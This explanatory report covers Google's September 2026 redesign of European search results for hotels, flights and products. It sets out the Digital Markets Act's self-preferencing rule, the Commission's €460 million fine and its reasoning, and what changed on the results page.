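# Google's September 2026 search redesign in Europe under the Digital Markets Act

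## What is the Digital Markets Act, and why does it reach Google's results page?

On 8 September 2026, Google changed how its search engine presents hotels, flights, restaurants and similar results to people in the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU member states, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. It did so to comply with the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU regulation that sets rules of conduct in advance for the largest digital platforms. Less than seven weeks earlier, the European Commission, which enforces the regulation, had fined Google €460 million for favouring its own services in search results. Foo reported in *Google warns of lower quality as it revamps Europe search results* that Google told Reuters the change was the largest reduction in quality in its search engine's 29-year history. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Google made EU search worse, and announced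 it* that every figure behind that warning comes from Google.

### How the law works

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) binds "gatekeepers", companies that the Commission has designated because businesses depend on them to reach users. Designation is based mostly on numerical thresholds. The law lists ten kinds of "core platform service", including search engines, and presumes that a company providing one is a gatekeeper if it meets three tests. The company must have had EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year. It must offer the same service in at least three member states. The service must also have had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of the last three years. A company that meets these tests has two months to notify the Commission.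 It can argue that its service is an exception, but only with evidence that plainly calls the presumption into question.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, notified the European Commission of nine services on 3 July 2023. The *Commission Decision of 5.9.2023 designating Alphabet as a gatekeeper* (2023) covered eight of them, including Google Search. It left out Gmail, the only service for which Alphabet had contested the presumption. The dispute over Google Search has therefore been about what the DMA requires, with little dispute about whether it applies.

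Once the Commission designates a service, the company has six months to comply with the duties in Articles 5, 6 and 7 of the regulation. Google's deadline was 7 March 2024. Under Article 8(1), the gatekeeper must "ensure and demonstrate compliance" with these duties, and its measures must be effective in achieving the aims of the law and of the particular duty. It must also report to the Commission on what it has done, which Google has so far done each March. The Commission can specify the measures itself, but in this case it investigated whether Google's own measures fell short. Google therefore designed each of the page layouts discussed here, although it did so in long talks with the Commission and the businesses affected.

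Under ordinary competition law, by contrast, the Commission has to define a market, show that a company dominates it and prove an abuse, all after the conduct has taken place. In the Google Shopping case, it found in 2017 that Google had illegally favoured its own price comparison service on the results page. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Strategic Market Status Investigation into Google's General Search and Search Advertising Services* (2025), a submission to the British competition authority, the investigation had taken seven years and the courts took seven more, and traffic to rival comparison sites kept falling under a remedy that Google had designed.

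The institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the DMA as the EU's attempt to repair such shortcomings by setting rules in advance and requiring the company to prove that its compliance works. The process has been quicker under the DMA, but it still took 28 months from the opening of the investigation into Google Search to the fine. Companies also still draft their own remedies, which is the feature of the Shopping case that the institute criticises most.

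### What Article 6(5) forbids

The relevant duty is Article 6(5), which bans self-preferencing. As the Brussels think tank Bruegel (2022) explains, platforms sometimes offer their own products alongside those of rivals, and can then promote their own. Article 6(5) forbids a gatekeeper to favour its own services and products over a third party's similar ones when it ranks results, or when it does the crawling and indexing behind the ranking. Crawling means visiting web pages automatically, and indexing means storing what the crawler finds. The gatekeeper must also apply "transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions" to its ranking.

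The Digital Markets Act defines "ranking" much more broadly than the order of links on the page. For a search engine, ranking means the relevance it gives to results as it presents, organises or communicates them, whatever the technical means. Search results include any information in any format returned in response to a query, paid or unpaid, including direct answers and anything shown alongside the ordinary links or embedded in them. A box of hotels with a map and photographs is therefore a search result, and Google could breach Article 6(5) through the box's size, position or visual features even if it ordered every ordinary link fairly.

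Article 6(5) compares services with services, so applying it to the hotel box requires deciding whether the box is a service in its own right or a way of laying out search results. Google must treat Booking.com's equivalent no less favourably than the box only if the box is a service, because otherwise Google has no second service to favour. Recital 51, in the law's explanatory preamble, gives some support to the view that it is a service. It gives as an example groups of results on one topic, shown along with the rest, that certain users regard or use as a service "distinct or additional to the online search engine".

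Google has leaned towards the second. Near Media's *Google Attempts to Redefine Its Local Services to Avoid DMA Compliance Consequences* describes a workshop at which the company presented the large map in restaurant results as "context" for the search, and treated individual hotels, tickets and products as "entities" outside the regulation. Near Media objects that if the rule doesn't cover maps and entities, it can change little. That seems right for hotel searches, where the map and the list of hotels are most of what makes Google's unit attractive.

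### Three parties and one hotel search

When someone searches for "hotels Brussels", an example from Google's *EU Digital Markets Act (EU DMA) Compliance Report* (2025), Google can answer with a unit of its own, a separate block on the results page with its own layout. Outside Europe, such a search produces sponsored links, booking recommendations and price comparison tools, according to Ars Technica's *Google complies with EU rules for travel searches* (2026). Google runs a travel advertising business, so it has an interest in keeping people in these units.

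Booking.com and Expedia do roughly the same job as Google's hotel unit and compete with it for the same searchers. They are vertical search services, sites that search or compare offers in one field (Google also calls them aggregators). They can serve only people who reach their sites, and many people start at Google.

The dispute also involves direct suppliers, the businesses that provide the service themselves. Google's example is the Hotel Amigo. A hotel would generally rather have guests book on its own site. In *New competition rules come with trade-offs*, a post written soon after the DMA duties took effect, Google argues on hotels' behalf that intermediaries typically charge large commissions, while a click from Google's results was free.

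Article 6(5) directly addresses only one of these conflicts, the one between Google and Booking.com, because those two offer similar services. The Hotel Amigo rents out rooms and does not compare hotels. Article 6(5) requires fair and non-discriminatory conditions, but it does not specify how to divide the page between the hotel and the sites that list it. Space at the top of a results page is limited, so Google can give one group more only by giving something else less. Google has emphasized this trade-off, and Near Media complains that the company presents itself as caught between two opposing sides. Both points seem fair. Hotels and booking sites do want incompatible things, but Google is also a competitor with its own units on the page, and it decides the layout.

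### The redesign of early 2024

Google announced its first changes in January 2024, in *An update on our preparations for the DMA*, and Google (2024) gave website owners the details on 15 February. Google would add new units of links to comparison sites, under headings such as "Places sites" and "Flight sites". It would also add filter buttons at the top of the page, so that a user who pressed "Places sites" saw only results from vertical search services. A comparison site or hotel that added the right code to its pages could have its ordinary link expanded into a sideways-scrolling row of tiles with pictures, prices and ratings.

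Google had made more than 20 product changes to comply with the Act by 5 March 2024, according to *Complying with the Digital Markets Act* (Bethell, 2024). Oliver Bethell, then Google's director of competition, warned that the changes might send more traffic to large intermediaries and less to hotels, airlines, merchants and restaurants.

The person looking for a hotel in Brussels still got a Google unit with a map and a list of hotels, but she could no longer filter or sort the hotels inside it. Google had also removed the links reserved for its separate services from the results, along with the shortcuts to those services in the menu bar. These included the Maps tab, and many users complained in Google's help forums about losing it. When she clicked on the Hotel Amigo, she saw a preview of Google's results for a search on the hotel's name, including offers and reviews from booking sites.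 She could also go straight to the hotel through a link to its website or a call button. The preview fitted Google's legal position because the click led to more search results rather than to another Google service.

Flight searches changed more noticeably. Google removed its Flights unit, which gave a full display of carriers, times and fares, and added a unit of links to airlines as well as the one for flight comparison sites. In shopping, comparison sites could now buy ads that led to their own pages. These ads appeared in the same block as the existing product ads, which led to merchants.

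Vertical search services were dissatisfied. *Google's noncompliance with the DMA*, a critique by the review site Yelp, described the new comparison-site unit as a module in the middle of the page that drew few clicks, partly because of its position and partly because it answered local queries with "best of" lists. Yelp found that only the "Comparison sites" filter button helped anyone but Google. The other buttons, such as "Open now" and "Top-rated", filtered Google's own local results. Yelp competes with those results and is not neutral, but its point about the buttons does not depend on its motives, because users saw Google's results by default and had to press a button to see its rivals' view.

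### From the investigation to the fine

The European Commission opened its investigation on 25 March 2024, eighteen days after the duties took effect. Its opening decision, *Case DMA.100193* (2024), went through the main measures in Google's first compliance report, including the comparison-site unit, the filters and the hotel preview. The Commission was investigating whether these measures stopped Google from ranking its own vertical search services above similar ones, and whether some of them could undermine effective compliance by leaving part of the favourable treatment in place.

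The visible page stayed the same for the next eight months. In November 2024, in *An update on our compliance with the DMA*, Bethell repeated his March figure of more than 20 modifications to Google Search, now as a tally for the past year. Google's 2025 compliance report confirms that the company changed nothing further under Article 6(5) after 6 March 2024.

In November, Google proposed larger units in equal formats, so that users could choose between results leading to comparison sites and results leading directly to suppliers. It also proposed formats that would let both groups show more prices and pictures, and new advertising units for comparison sites.

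Google also ran a short test in Germany, Belgium and Estonia of the results page that, it said, a few sites were demanding. The test removed the hotel map and the hotel results beneath it. Skift's *Google Reverts to '10 Blue Links' for Travel Search Results* (2024) shows that only plain links to online travel agencies remained below the advertisements, with no way into Google's travel business. In December, Bethell reported in *Sharing data on our DMA hotels test* that users had been less satisfied with this page.

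That same month, more than 20 of the price comparison sites the proposal was meant for, including Idealo, Kelkoo and PriceRunner, criticised it in an open letter, which Foo covered in *Rivals criticise Google's search result changes, call for EU antitrust charges*. They accused Google of ignoring their feedback and of reworking "the same non-compliant solution for months", and asked the Commission to press charges.

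In its compliance report submitted on 6 March 2025, Google maintained that the 2024 measures satisfied Article 6(5). On 19 March, the Commission sent Google its preliminary findings, a formal statement of the case to which the company could respond. According to the European Commission's final decision, *Case DMA.100193* (2026), the Commission had provisionally concluded that Google still gave favourable ranking to services distinct from or additional to its search engine, including comparison shopping.

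Google made another proposal in July 2025 and revised it by October after criticism from vertical search services, according to Reuters' *Google offers to tweak search results as EU antitrust fine looms* (2025), which cites a document the agency had seen. As of February 2026, Google had not implemented any of the proposals it had made since the charges, according to Republic World's *Google Reportedly Tests Changes to Search Results Ahead of EU Fine* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story.

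The same story, based on one unnamed person with direct knowledge of the plan, said Google would go further than the earlier redesign. It would test a page that showed the top-ranked vertical search services by default, without users having to press a button. Hotels, airlines and restaurants would appear above or below those services, with live data from their own feeds. The test would start with searches for lodging and extend to flights and other services later.

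By the summer, Google was testing new layouts for shopping, hotels and flights, which the Commission considered substantial progress. The Commission still fined Google for the results page it had been running since March 2024. On 23 July 2026, it announced a €460 million fine for favouring Google's own services in search and a separate €430 million fine over Google's app store (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). It gave the company 60 days to comply.

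## What did the European Commission find unlawful in July 2026?

The European Commission found that Google displays nine of its own services more prominently in search results than similar services from other companies. The breach began on 7 March 2024, when the duty took effect, and was continuing when the Commission adopted its decision on 23 July 2026. The Commission released the full text on 3 September, according to MLex's *EU publishes text of Google sanction under self-preferencing rules* (2026), five days before Google redesigned its search page.

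### Nine services

In its announcement on the day of the decision, the European Commission named shopping, hotels, transport and sports, but the decision covers more than these. PPC Land, a marketing news site, read all 153 pages and found the full list in recital 92, one of the numbered paragraphs in which the Commission gives its reasons.

Six of the nine services answer what the Commission calls transactional queries, from people who want to buy or book something:

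- products, which covers both a unit of paid product ads and a unit of free listings
- flights
- trains
- lodging
- local places, such as restaurants
- Google Maps, which the Commission had already designated as a core platform service of its own in 2023

The other three answer "content" queries: translation, sports results and games. Google's AI-generated answers are not on the list.

The Commission considered games as well as hotels and flights, and spent several pages on the solitaire game that Google offers on its results page. Its reasoning is easiest to follow in this example, because almost nobody would describe playing solitaire as searching the web.

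### The three-part test

Article 6(5) forbids favouring one's own services in a single sentence. In recital 26 of the decision, the Commission turned that sentence into three conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Google offers a service that is distinct from, or additional to, its search engine, and shows it in or alongside the search results.
2. Other companies offer similar services that also appear in the results.
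3. Google treats its own service more favourably.

Most of the legal argument is about the first condition. To decide whether a unit is a distinct service, the Commission compares it with the legal definition of a search engine, which the DMA takes from a 2019 EU regulation. Under that definition, a search engine lets people search "in principle, all websites" on any subject and returns results "in any format" in which they can find information related to their request (Franck and Hartl, 2025, *Coping with Undesirable Effects of DMA Implementation*).

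A unit can fall outside this definition because of what users can do with it. For transactional queries, the Commission excludes a unit if users can filter, interact with and compare competing offers on commercial criteria without leaving the results page, as a step towards a purchase. For content queries, it excludes a unit if users can do something on the page unrelated to searching the internet, such as translating a phrase.

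The Commission also places a unit outside the definition, and treats it as a distinct service, if Google fills it from a pre-selected pool of sources and does not search websites in general. This applies whatever users can do with the unit.

The second condition is easier to meet. The Commission asks whether the two services perform similar tasks and have similar functions. The services need not be identical, and users need not see one as a replacement for the other.

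For the third, the Commission considered every form of prominence: how often Google shows a service, how much information it displays, whether it adds pictures or a featured position, and what users can do there. It also considered what rivals must do to get the same prominence. Requiring them, without justification, to become Google's business partners first isn't equal treatment, because it turns competitors into suppliers of Google's own service.

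### The hotel search

In the page layout the Commission examined, a search for hotels produced a row of buttons below the search box, which Google calls query shortcut chips. According to PPC Land, these opened a selector for up to six guests, a calendar for check-in and check-out, and filters such as "top-rated" or "city centre". The lodging unit had a map that users could zoom and drag, with a pin for each matching hotel. Below the map was a list of up to four places to stay. Prices appeared if a hotel had supplied them to Google.

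Google had removed the filters from the unit in 2024, but the chips a short way up the page did much the same job for someone looking for a room. Pressing a chip changed which hotels appeared on the map, although formally it only added words to the query, which is how the European Commission described the chips when it opened the case. Under the Commission's test, the chips' effect on the map made the unit a place to compare offers, and therefore a distinct service.

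The sources of the lodging unit's data also suggested that it was a distinct service. Google compiled the hotel data from crawling, its own observations, licensed data, user contributions, and information submitted by hotels and vertical search services. This evidence is weaker than the evidence about filters, since crawling was one of the sources and a modern search engine might reasonably use all of them. The Commission didn't need it to establish that the unit was distinct.

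Booking.com and its competitors also let people filter and compare hotels, and they appear in Google's results, so there was little doubt that the second condition was met.

On the third, Google could point to the separate unit, filter button and expanded links with pictures and prices that it had given those sites in 2024. The Commission replied that these additions did not make up for the prominence of Google's own units. No rival had a comparable map, or even a link from the results page to its own map. Google's previews of local businesses, by contrast, kept buttons for directions, addresses and, for some restaurants, table reservations, all of which opened Google Maps. A vertical search service also had to qualify and get onto an internal Google list before it could appear under the filter button or have its link expanded for lodging searches.

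Franck and Hartl had reached much the same conclusion about hotels a year earlier by looking at the page. On 4 December 2024, they ran the same search for a Hamburg hotel through servers in 20 EEA countries, Britain, the United States and India. The hotel box in the EEA looked identical at first glance to the one shown elsewhere, and differed mainly in where clicks led. Outside the EEA, a click anywhere on the box opened the separate Google Hotels service. Inside the EEA, a click on a hotel opened the preview that Google had introduced for the DMA, which still linked to Google Maps.

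They concluded that the box had features of a hotel price comparison service and that its display and parts of the preview broke Article 6(5). They did not find clear evidence of a breach in the unit of comparison sites, and they thought the expanded links were lawful. Their conclusion on hotels is useful support for the Commission because they worked independently and disagree with part of its legal method.

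### Solitaire and football scores

Someone who types "play solitaire" into Google gets an interactive box with a play button and an arrow that opens a menu of Google's other games and tools. Google codes these games itself. The box therefore fails the definition of a search engine on both grounds, because playing solitaire isn't searching and the game doesn't come from a website. Google also lists other companies' browser game sites, but its own game is ready to play as soon as the user asks for one.

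When someone asks about a match or a league, Google answers in a sports pane that it fills mostly with data licensed from a specific group of providers. The Commission concluded that the pane was a distinct service because this data wasn't the output of a search across websites. Sites such as Kicker in Germany, L'Équipe in France and Flashscore's Spanish edition also report sports results, but Google indexes and ranks these sites in the conventional way.

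As PPC Land reports it, this finding depends on where the data comes from, the less secure of the Commission's two grounds. Franck and Hartl had argued against using the data's source as a test on its own. They argued that the legal definition of a search engine is meant to determine which companies the DMA binds, not to set the limits of Article 6(5). They also point out that the DMA defines ranking regardless of the technology used. They worry that a strict reading would discourage search engines from improving how they gather information.

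The sourcing ground produces an odd result for a rule about prominence. If Google extracted the same score from crawled web pages and displayed it in the same pane, users would see no difference and Kicker would lose just as much attention. Yet the pane would no longer be a distinct service on this ground, so Google could display it as prominently as it liked.

The Commission's view has some merit, however. When Google licenses sports scores, a site without a contract can't get its scores into the pane however good its pages are, whereas any site can in principle rise in a ranking of crawled pages. If a court rejected the sourcing ground, the findings on hotels and games could stand on what users can do with those units, but the finding on sports would need another basis.

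### Product advertisements

Shopping differs from the other services because Google's competitors already appear inside its paid unit. Only comparison-shopping services, which compare prices across shops, may bid for space there. A shop that wants to advertise has to give its offers to one of these services and pay it, and the service decides which offers to bid on. Google's own service, Google Shopping, bids in the same auctions.

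The unit appears only if it passes three checks. Google first needs enough ads that meet its relevance and quality standards. Those ads then compete in an auction for the slots. Google shows the resulting block only if it beats the ordinary text ads competing for the same space.

Nearly all the ads in the unit are labelled "Shop now" and lead to a shop. The Commission says ads labelled "Compare offers", which lead to a comparison site, take up an insignificant fraction of the space. Comparison sites can also buy ads for their service as a whole, but users see these only after pressing the "Comparison sites" button above the unit.

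The Commission found that the unit functions as a comparison-shopping service and that its contents come from partners who meet Google's criteria. Both findings make it a distinct service. Rivals' ability to bid for space does not change this if they must become Google's partners to appear.

Google's free product listings had advantages too. They opened into a preview with prices, availability, ratings, shipping costs and return policies, and from there into a longer list of shops. Google also put a "Products" tab at the top of the page, while no individual competitor had its own tab.

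The finding on paid ads may prove more contentious than the one on hotels. Franck and Hartl, writing about hotel ads, argue that the DMA allows search engines to fund themselves through advertising, so Google doesn't breach Article 6(5) merely by placing ads above ordinary links. This is compatible with the Commission's finding, which concerns what the product unit does, not the fact that it contains ads. But a row of ads with pictures and prices already works partly as a price comparison, so it is harder to distinguish the advertising from the comparison service than it is with an interactive hotel map.

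### Alphabet's defence

Alphabet, to which the Commission addressed the decision, mostly disputed how to read the law. It argued mainly that the DMA counts information in any format as a search result. Alphabet reasoned that if a hotel map is a search result, then showing it is part of what a search engine does, and Google has no second service to favour. On this reading, the phrase about searching "in principle, all websites" sets a minimum that a company must meet to count as a search engine, but doesn't restrict what the search engine may return.

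In support of this, Alphabet said that no search engine shows results from every website for a given query, because search engines select the kind of site that fits. It added that they have always helped buyers and sellers find each other, so their results will sometimes resemble an intermediary's. It also said that search engines supplement crawling with licensed data, feeds and direct uploads, because crawling can miss pages, return outdated information and handle non-text material badly.

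The Commission agreed that search output can take any format, but held that a unit's format doesn't determine its purpose. The EU regulation's definition supports the Commission because it counts among search results any "product, service or information" embedded in the ordinary results. Something can therefore be both a search result and a service, which greatly weakens Alphabet's central argument. Alphabet's point about crawling is stronger, but it mainly affects the sourcing ground and leaves the functional ground intact.

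Alphabet also argued that a unit is a separate service only if people use it for a different purpose, and that the Commission needed evidence of what users expect and do. The Commission replied that it can judge a unit's purpose objectively, from its functions and the tasks it performs, without surveying anyone.

Alphabet has a better case on this point, because recital 51 of the DMA refers to what "certain end users" consider or use as a distinct service. Franck and Hartl also treat this as a question of fact about users, but they read "certain" to mean that a fairly small but significant number of users is enough, and they accept a unit's functions as evidence of how people see it. Even on their approach, Alphabet would have had trouble defending a hotel map that people can filter by price range or date. The choice of method matters more for units with few functions, such as a plain display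 of scores.

On the second condition, Alphabet argued that a rival's service is similar only if users treat it as an alternative to Google's, which is much the same test competition lawyers use to define a market. The Commission answered that lawmakers had deliberately left market definition out of the DMA, so it had no reason to read it into the word "similar". Franck and Hartl also read the word broadly. They consider a service similar if Google could hurt it commercially by favouring its own.

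Alphabet's last main objection was that the Commission had produced no evidence of harm to vertical search services, suppliers or users. The Commission replied, in recital 680, that it didn't have to look for such evidence when judging how serious the breach was. Recital 11 of the Digital Markets Act supports this position, because it sets the aim of keeping markets fair and contestable "independently from the actual, potential or presumed effects" of a gatekeeper's conduct on competition. The Commission added that a loss of prominence can itself count as a disadvantage to the businesses that users would otherwise have seen. The finding therefore doesn't depend on how many visitors or bookings any rival lost, which makes it easier to defend in court.

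### The fine

For a first offence, the DMA caps a fine at 10% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year. Alphabet's turnover in 2025 was $402.8 billion, which the Commission converted to about €356.5 billion. The calculation, which PPC Land takes from the decision, is short:

- Maximum fine: 10% of €356.5 billion, or about €35.7 billion
- Actual fine: €460 million, or about 0.13% of €356.5 billion

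The fine was therefore about 1.3% of the maximum, and less than Alphabet takes in during half a day. *The High Stakes Behind the EU’s €890M Google DMA Fine* (Kirkwood, 2026) puts the Commission's fine in the Shopping case at €2.42 billion, more than five times as much, although that case concerned only one service.

The Commission considered the breach serious because it extended across the EU and affected many businesses and users. It classed the duration, about 28 months, as medium. It found no aggravating circumstances, and the only factor it counted in Google's favour was that this was one of the first decisions under the DMA.

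Alphabet had argued that it should not be fined because the case was novel, and cited older competition cases in which the Commission had held back on fines. The Commission replied that novelty had been only one of several reasons in those cases. It also held that Alphabet "could not have been unaware" of the breach, pointing to Alphabet's suggestion in June 2024 that it could meet the Commission's concerns by removing designs that seemed to benefit a separate Google service. This is weaker evidence than the Commission claims, because a company can offer a concession without accepting that the law requires it.

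In a separate decision about Google Play, the Commission fined Google €430 million for restricting app developers who wanted to direct customers to cheaper offers elsewhere.

### The order

Google had 60 days to end the breach, starting from the day the Commission notified it of the decision. The text doesn't give that date, but counting from 23 July puts the deadline at 21 September 2026, thirteen days after the redesign. Google also had to explain within the 60 days how it planned to comply. The order forbids it to repeat the conduct or do anything with an equivalent aim or effect. An appeal would not suspend these duties, and if Google still didn't comply, the Commission could impose daily penalties through a further decision.

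In recital 713, the Commission let Google choose how to change its results page rather than prescribing a new one. The options it described ranged from keeping Google's own services as prominent as they were, while giving similar services from other companies equal prominence, to no longer giving Google's own services prominence at all. A Commission official described the same choice, according to Movimiento Europeo's *European Commission fines Google €890 million for favouring its services*.

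Google had known of both options since March 2025, when the Commission set them out in its preliminary findings. The Commission did not order Google to remove the map or the filters from the hotel search. Google could keep them if it gave Booking.com and similar sites the same prominence, though which option it should have chosen is in dispute.

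## What changed on the results page in September 2026?

On 8 September 2026, Google replaced its own box of hotels on European results pages with two new units, one for booking and comparison sites and one for the hotels themselves. Searches for flights, long-distance trains and buses, and products show the same pair of units. Google published instructions for the affected businesses on the same day, according to its *Latest documentation updates* (2026).

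The idea dates back to at least July 2025, when Google was proposing a layout called "Option B" that added two stacked boxes to the page, one of them for vertical search services, according to Hospitality Today's *Google’s DMA search fix may boost Booking.com—not hotels* (2025). By 23 July 2026, the day of the fine, some people in the EU could see something close to the final version. Lluc B. Penycate, a specialist in hotel search, and his colleague Neus de Pedro saw it in searches such as "Hotels in Playa de Palma", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Hotel Search Updates In EU Based On DMA* (2026).

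### A search for hotels in Paris

A search for "hotels in Paris", the example in Google's instructions for hotel booking sites, brings up the aggregator unit, where Google shows listings from one booking or comparison site at a time. Google ranks the sites that qualify and shows the first one's listings by default. If Expedia ranked first, the user would see Expedia's listings for hotels in Paris, perhaps with photographs, prices or star ratings. Clicking any of them would take the user to Expedia's website.

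She can also pick another site, if Google lists any, and see its hotels. Only one site's listings can be open at a time. On launch day, Penycate saw Expedia, Priceline and Reserving among the choices, according to posts collected by Search Engine Roundtable (2026). He had pointed out in July that people now choose a platform before a hotel, and that each platform works as a small hotel search engine inside Google's page.

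Comparison sites now have a much better position than they had before. In a search from France in November 2024, Google's unit of links to sites such as Booking.com and Trivago appeared at the bottom of the results, according to 10 Minutes News for Hoteliers (2024).

Penycate wrote that the booking sites appeared "alongside Google". He may have meant that Google's own hotel service was one of the choices, but his post is too short to be sure, and Google's instructions don't mention that service taking part. If it does take part, Google is ranking itself against Expedia inside the unit, which makes the order of the list very important.

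The order of the booking sites matters a great deal. In an ordinary list of links, the second result looks much like the first, but here the first site gets an open block with pictures and prices, while the others stay closed until someone selects them. Foo reported that Google's algorithm decides the order. On its page for website owners, Google says only that it shows what is most helpful for the query, and refers readers to its general guidelines for the people who rate its search quality. It gives no separate criteria there for placing one booking site above another.

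The supplier unit appears directly above or below the aggregator unit. It lists individual hotels and hotel brands, with links to their own websites.

The ordinary links are still on the page. On 9 September, Malte Landwehr, another search specialist whose screenshots Search Engine Roundtable collected, found links to Tripadvisor and Trivago that showed a sliding row of hotels instead of the usual text description. Google introduced these rows in 2024. To get one, a site must add code that describes at least three hotels or other items, according to Search Engine Journal's *New Google Guide To Regional Search Features & Eligibility*.

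*DMA Fallout* (Lamba, 2026), an article for managers of holiday homes, reports that the redesign also left Google's paid hotel listings in Europe unchanged.

### Getting into the aggregator unit

Google admits online travel agencies, comparison-shopping services, directories and metasearch engines (which compare prices from several booking sites). A site must first get Google's approval as a vertical search service. It must also meet Google's quality standards and content policies and have listings that fit the search. Travel sites apply through an online form, and product comparison sites through a separate contact form.

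The site then has to supply data, and what Google asks for depends on the search:

- **Hotels:** a feed describing each property, and another with current prices
- **Flights:** a live connection to the site's own system
- **Long-distance trains and buses:** a live connection of the same kind
- **Products:** product data supplied through Google's existing arrangements for comparison-shopping services

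A feed is a file that the site sends to Google in advance and updates regularly. With a live connection (an API), Google can request information from the site when someone searches. Flight prices and seat availability can change within minutes, so a feed would often be wrong.

The property feed for hotels contains names, addresses, phone numbers, photographs, star ratings and amenities. Its format is new, so Google is temporarily offering to convert the hotel lists that booking sites already send. The sites have to finish moving to the new format by the end of 2026. They can keep using their current feeds for prices, under the same accuracy rules.

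Google promises to use a site's property feed only to fill that site's own block, and never to improve Google's services or a competitor's block. This appears to answer one of the objections in the July decision, that rivals had to supply Google's own service to be seen. Under the new arrangement, Expedia's data fills a block of Expedia's hotels, and clicks on it go to Expedia. However, Google's instructions contain no similar promise about prices.

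The need for approval is harder to reconcile with the decision, because the Commission had criticised a similar requirement in the 2024 features. Google still decides who counts as a vertical search service and requires technical work before a site can appear. Some of this seems unavoidable, because Google can't show a booking site's current prices without first obtaining them. But a large site that already sends Google its hotels and prices can join with little effort, whereas a small one may have to build the connection first.

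Landwehr noticed a different approach in a product search on 9 September, when the "Product sites" block included a site that, he said, didn't provide the proper code on its pages. This fits Google's new instructions, under which product data comes through the comparison-shopping programme.

### Getting into the supplier unit

The requirements for hotels are much lighter. On its page about the supplier unit, Google requires only that the business provide the service itself and that its website serve people in the EEA. An airline or a shop can qualify on the same terms. There is no application or approval process.

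A hotel doesn't need to send a feed either, because Google can build the listing from what its crawler finds on the hotel's website, though the hotel may send one for a fuller listing. Treating hotels differently from booking sites makes sense, since a single hotel has one address and a handful of photographs, while a booking site has thousands of properties whose prices keep changing. It also saves small hotels from hiring someone to connect their systems to Google.

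However, Google shows the supplier unit only when it also shows an aggregator unit. If no approved booking site had suitable listings for a search in a small town, Google would show no aggregator unit, so the town's hotels would get no unit either. Google sets this condition even though it doesn't need the booking sites' data to list the hotels, and it sets no equivalent condition for the aggregator unit.

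Accounts of the supplier unit's position differ. Foo described a carousel, a row that scrolls sideways, below the vertical search services. Penycate also found the hotels' own websites below the booking sites in July. Google's instructions allow either order, depending on the relevance and quality of the results for that search. Foo may have been describing the usual order, and Google all the possible ones. If so, how often the supplier unit appears first will matter more to hotels than Google's rule allowing it to.

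Foo also described one vertical search service at the top, followed by two others with fewer details. Those two are probably the alternatives that a user can open in the layout Google's instructions describe, although Search Engine Journal's *Google Rolls Out Redesigned Search Results Across The EEA* treats Foo's description as a different layout. The number of alternatives probably varies, since Google mentions no fixed number, and Penycate named three booking sites and said there were others.

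### What disappeared

Penycate reported on launch day that Google's map and hotel block was gone. Skift, a travel news company, described what people could no longer do in the supplier unit, and Landwehr tested the map he found. The table compares these accounts and Google's instructions with the old page, mostly as the Commission described it in its July decision.

| Feature | Before the redesign | After the redesign |
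|---|---|---|
| Travel dates | Calendar above Google's hotel results | No filtering by date in the supplier unit |
| Prices | Shown if a hotel had sent them to Google | No live prices in the supplier unit; booking sites must supply current prices for their own listings |
| Filters | Buttons such as "top-rated" and "city centre" | No tags such as "budget" or "boutique" in the supplier unit |
| Map | Users could zoom, drag and select hotels | A map in at least one search, but clicking it didn't open Google Maps |
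| Clicks on a hotel | Opened a preview with more Google results | Go to the booking site from its listings, or to the hotel's own site from the supplier unit |
| Holiday homes | A separate unit with prices | Unit removed |

Most of the losses are in hotel results, while booking sites' listings still show current prices. Google doesn't mention a calendar inside a booking site's block in its instructions, so a traveller with fixed dates probably has to click through to the site and enter them there. Google also doesn't specify which night the prices in the block are for, and a price for another night is not much help to someone who needs a room on a particular weekend.

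The specialists and the press disagree about prices in the supplier unit. Foo and Skift reported that Google had removed real-time prices, but Penycate wrote on launch day that the new block for hotels showed "individual hotels, prices and links to their official websites". He had also seen prices there in July.

One possible explanation is that Google still shows a general price from a hotel's website or feed, but no longer a live price for the traveller's dates. Another is that Penycate saw a test version that Google had not yet replaced. Google's instructions don't show which is right, because they allow feeds to "enhance" a hotel's listing without specifying what the feeds may add. It therefore seems safer to say that Google removed live, date-specific prices from the supplier unit than that it removed all prices.

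The old system let travellers compare what several sites charged for the same room on the same night. *How travelers find hotel booking links*, a Google help page for hotels, describes a "booking module" on each hotel's details page. The module lists prices and links for a chosen check-in date and number of guests, with paid links marked as ads and free ones under "All options". In the new units, a traveller can see Expedia's hotels and then switch to Priceline's, but she has to remember the first price when she looks at the second.

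Flights are more complicated because some of the losses are old. Nick Fox, the senior vice-president who runs Google Search, complained in a video interview posted on 25 September that "you can't find real-time pricing for a flight" and that people booking a trip can't enter their dates, according to *Google drops live prices and trip dates in EU Search* (Rijo, 2026).

Fox's statement is too broad as a description of the whole page. Google's instructions require flight comparison sites to connect through a live interface, so their listings should be able to show current fares. His statement is more plausible if he meant results from Google or from airlines.

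Google had also given up much of its flight display when it removed its Flights unit in March 2024. The links to airlines and comparison sites that replaced it appeared under the headings "Airlines Options" and "Flight Sites", according to Calzada, Duch-Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Who benefits from Google’s SERP?*

Google must have kept some flight service on the page after that, because in July 2026 the Commission counted flights among the nine services that Google was still favouring. The September redesign therefore removed some or all of what was left. Landwehr captioned his flight screenshot of 9 September "Flights, Airlines, and Flight sites", which is close to the section names from 2024. Either the flight page changed less than the hotel page, or the new version had not yet reached him.

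Holiday homes lost the most, because Google removed their unit and neither of the new units covers them. In an email to its partners, quoted by PhocusWire, Google wrote that it was "not currently able to display" the unit in the EEA and hoped to bring back some form of it. Holiday homes can still appear in the sliding rows attached to ordinary links, and Google continues to use owners' data in Google Maps and on its separate hotel site. Skift (2026) calls these inconvenient places to look.

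Google hasn't explained why it rebuilt the results for hotels but not for holiday homes. Lamba observes that hotel search sits next to hotel advertising, which earns Google money, while the unit for holiday homes was free. Lamba doesn't claim that this was the reason. Time may also have been a factor, since Google had been testing hotel layouts for months and had less than two weeks left before the Commission's deadline.

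### Weather, sport and translation

Google still answers some questions itself with a chart, a score or a tool, but it may now add a row of links to specialist sites, which it calls the "ecosystem carousel". The row can appear for weather, sport, finance and translation searches, on both phones and computers. Someone who looks up a football result, for example, still gets the score from Google but may also see tiles that link directly to sports sites.

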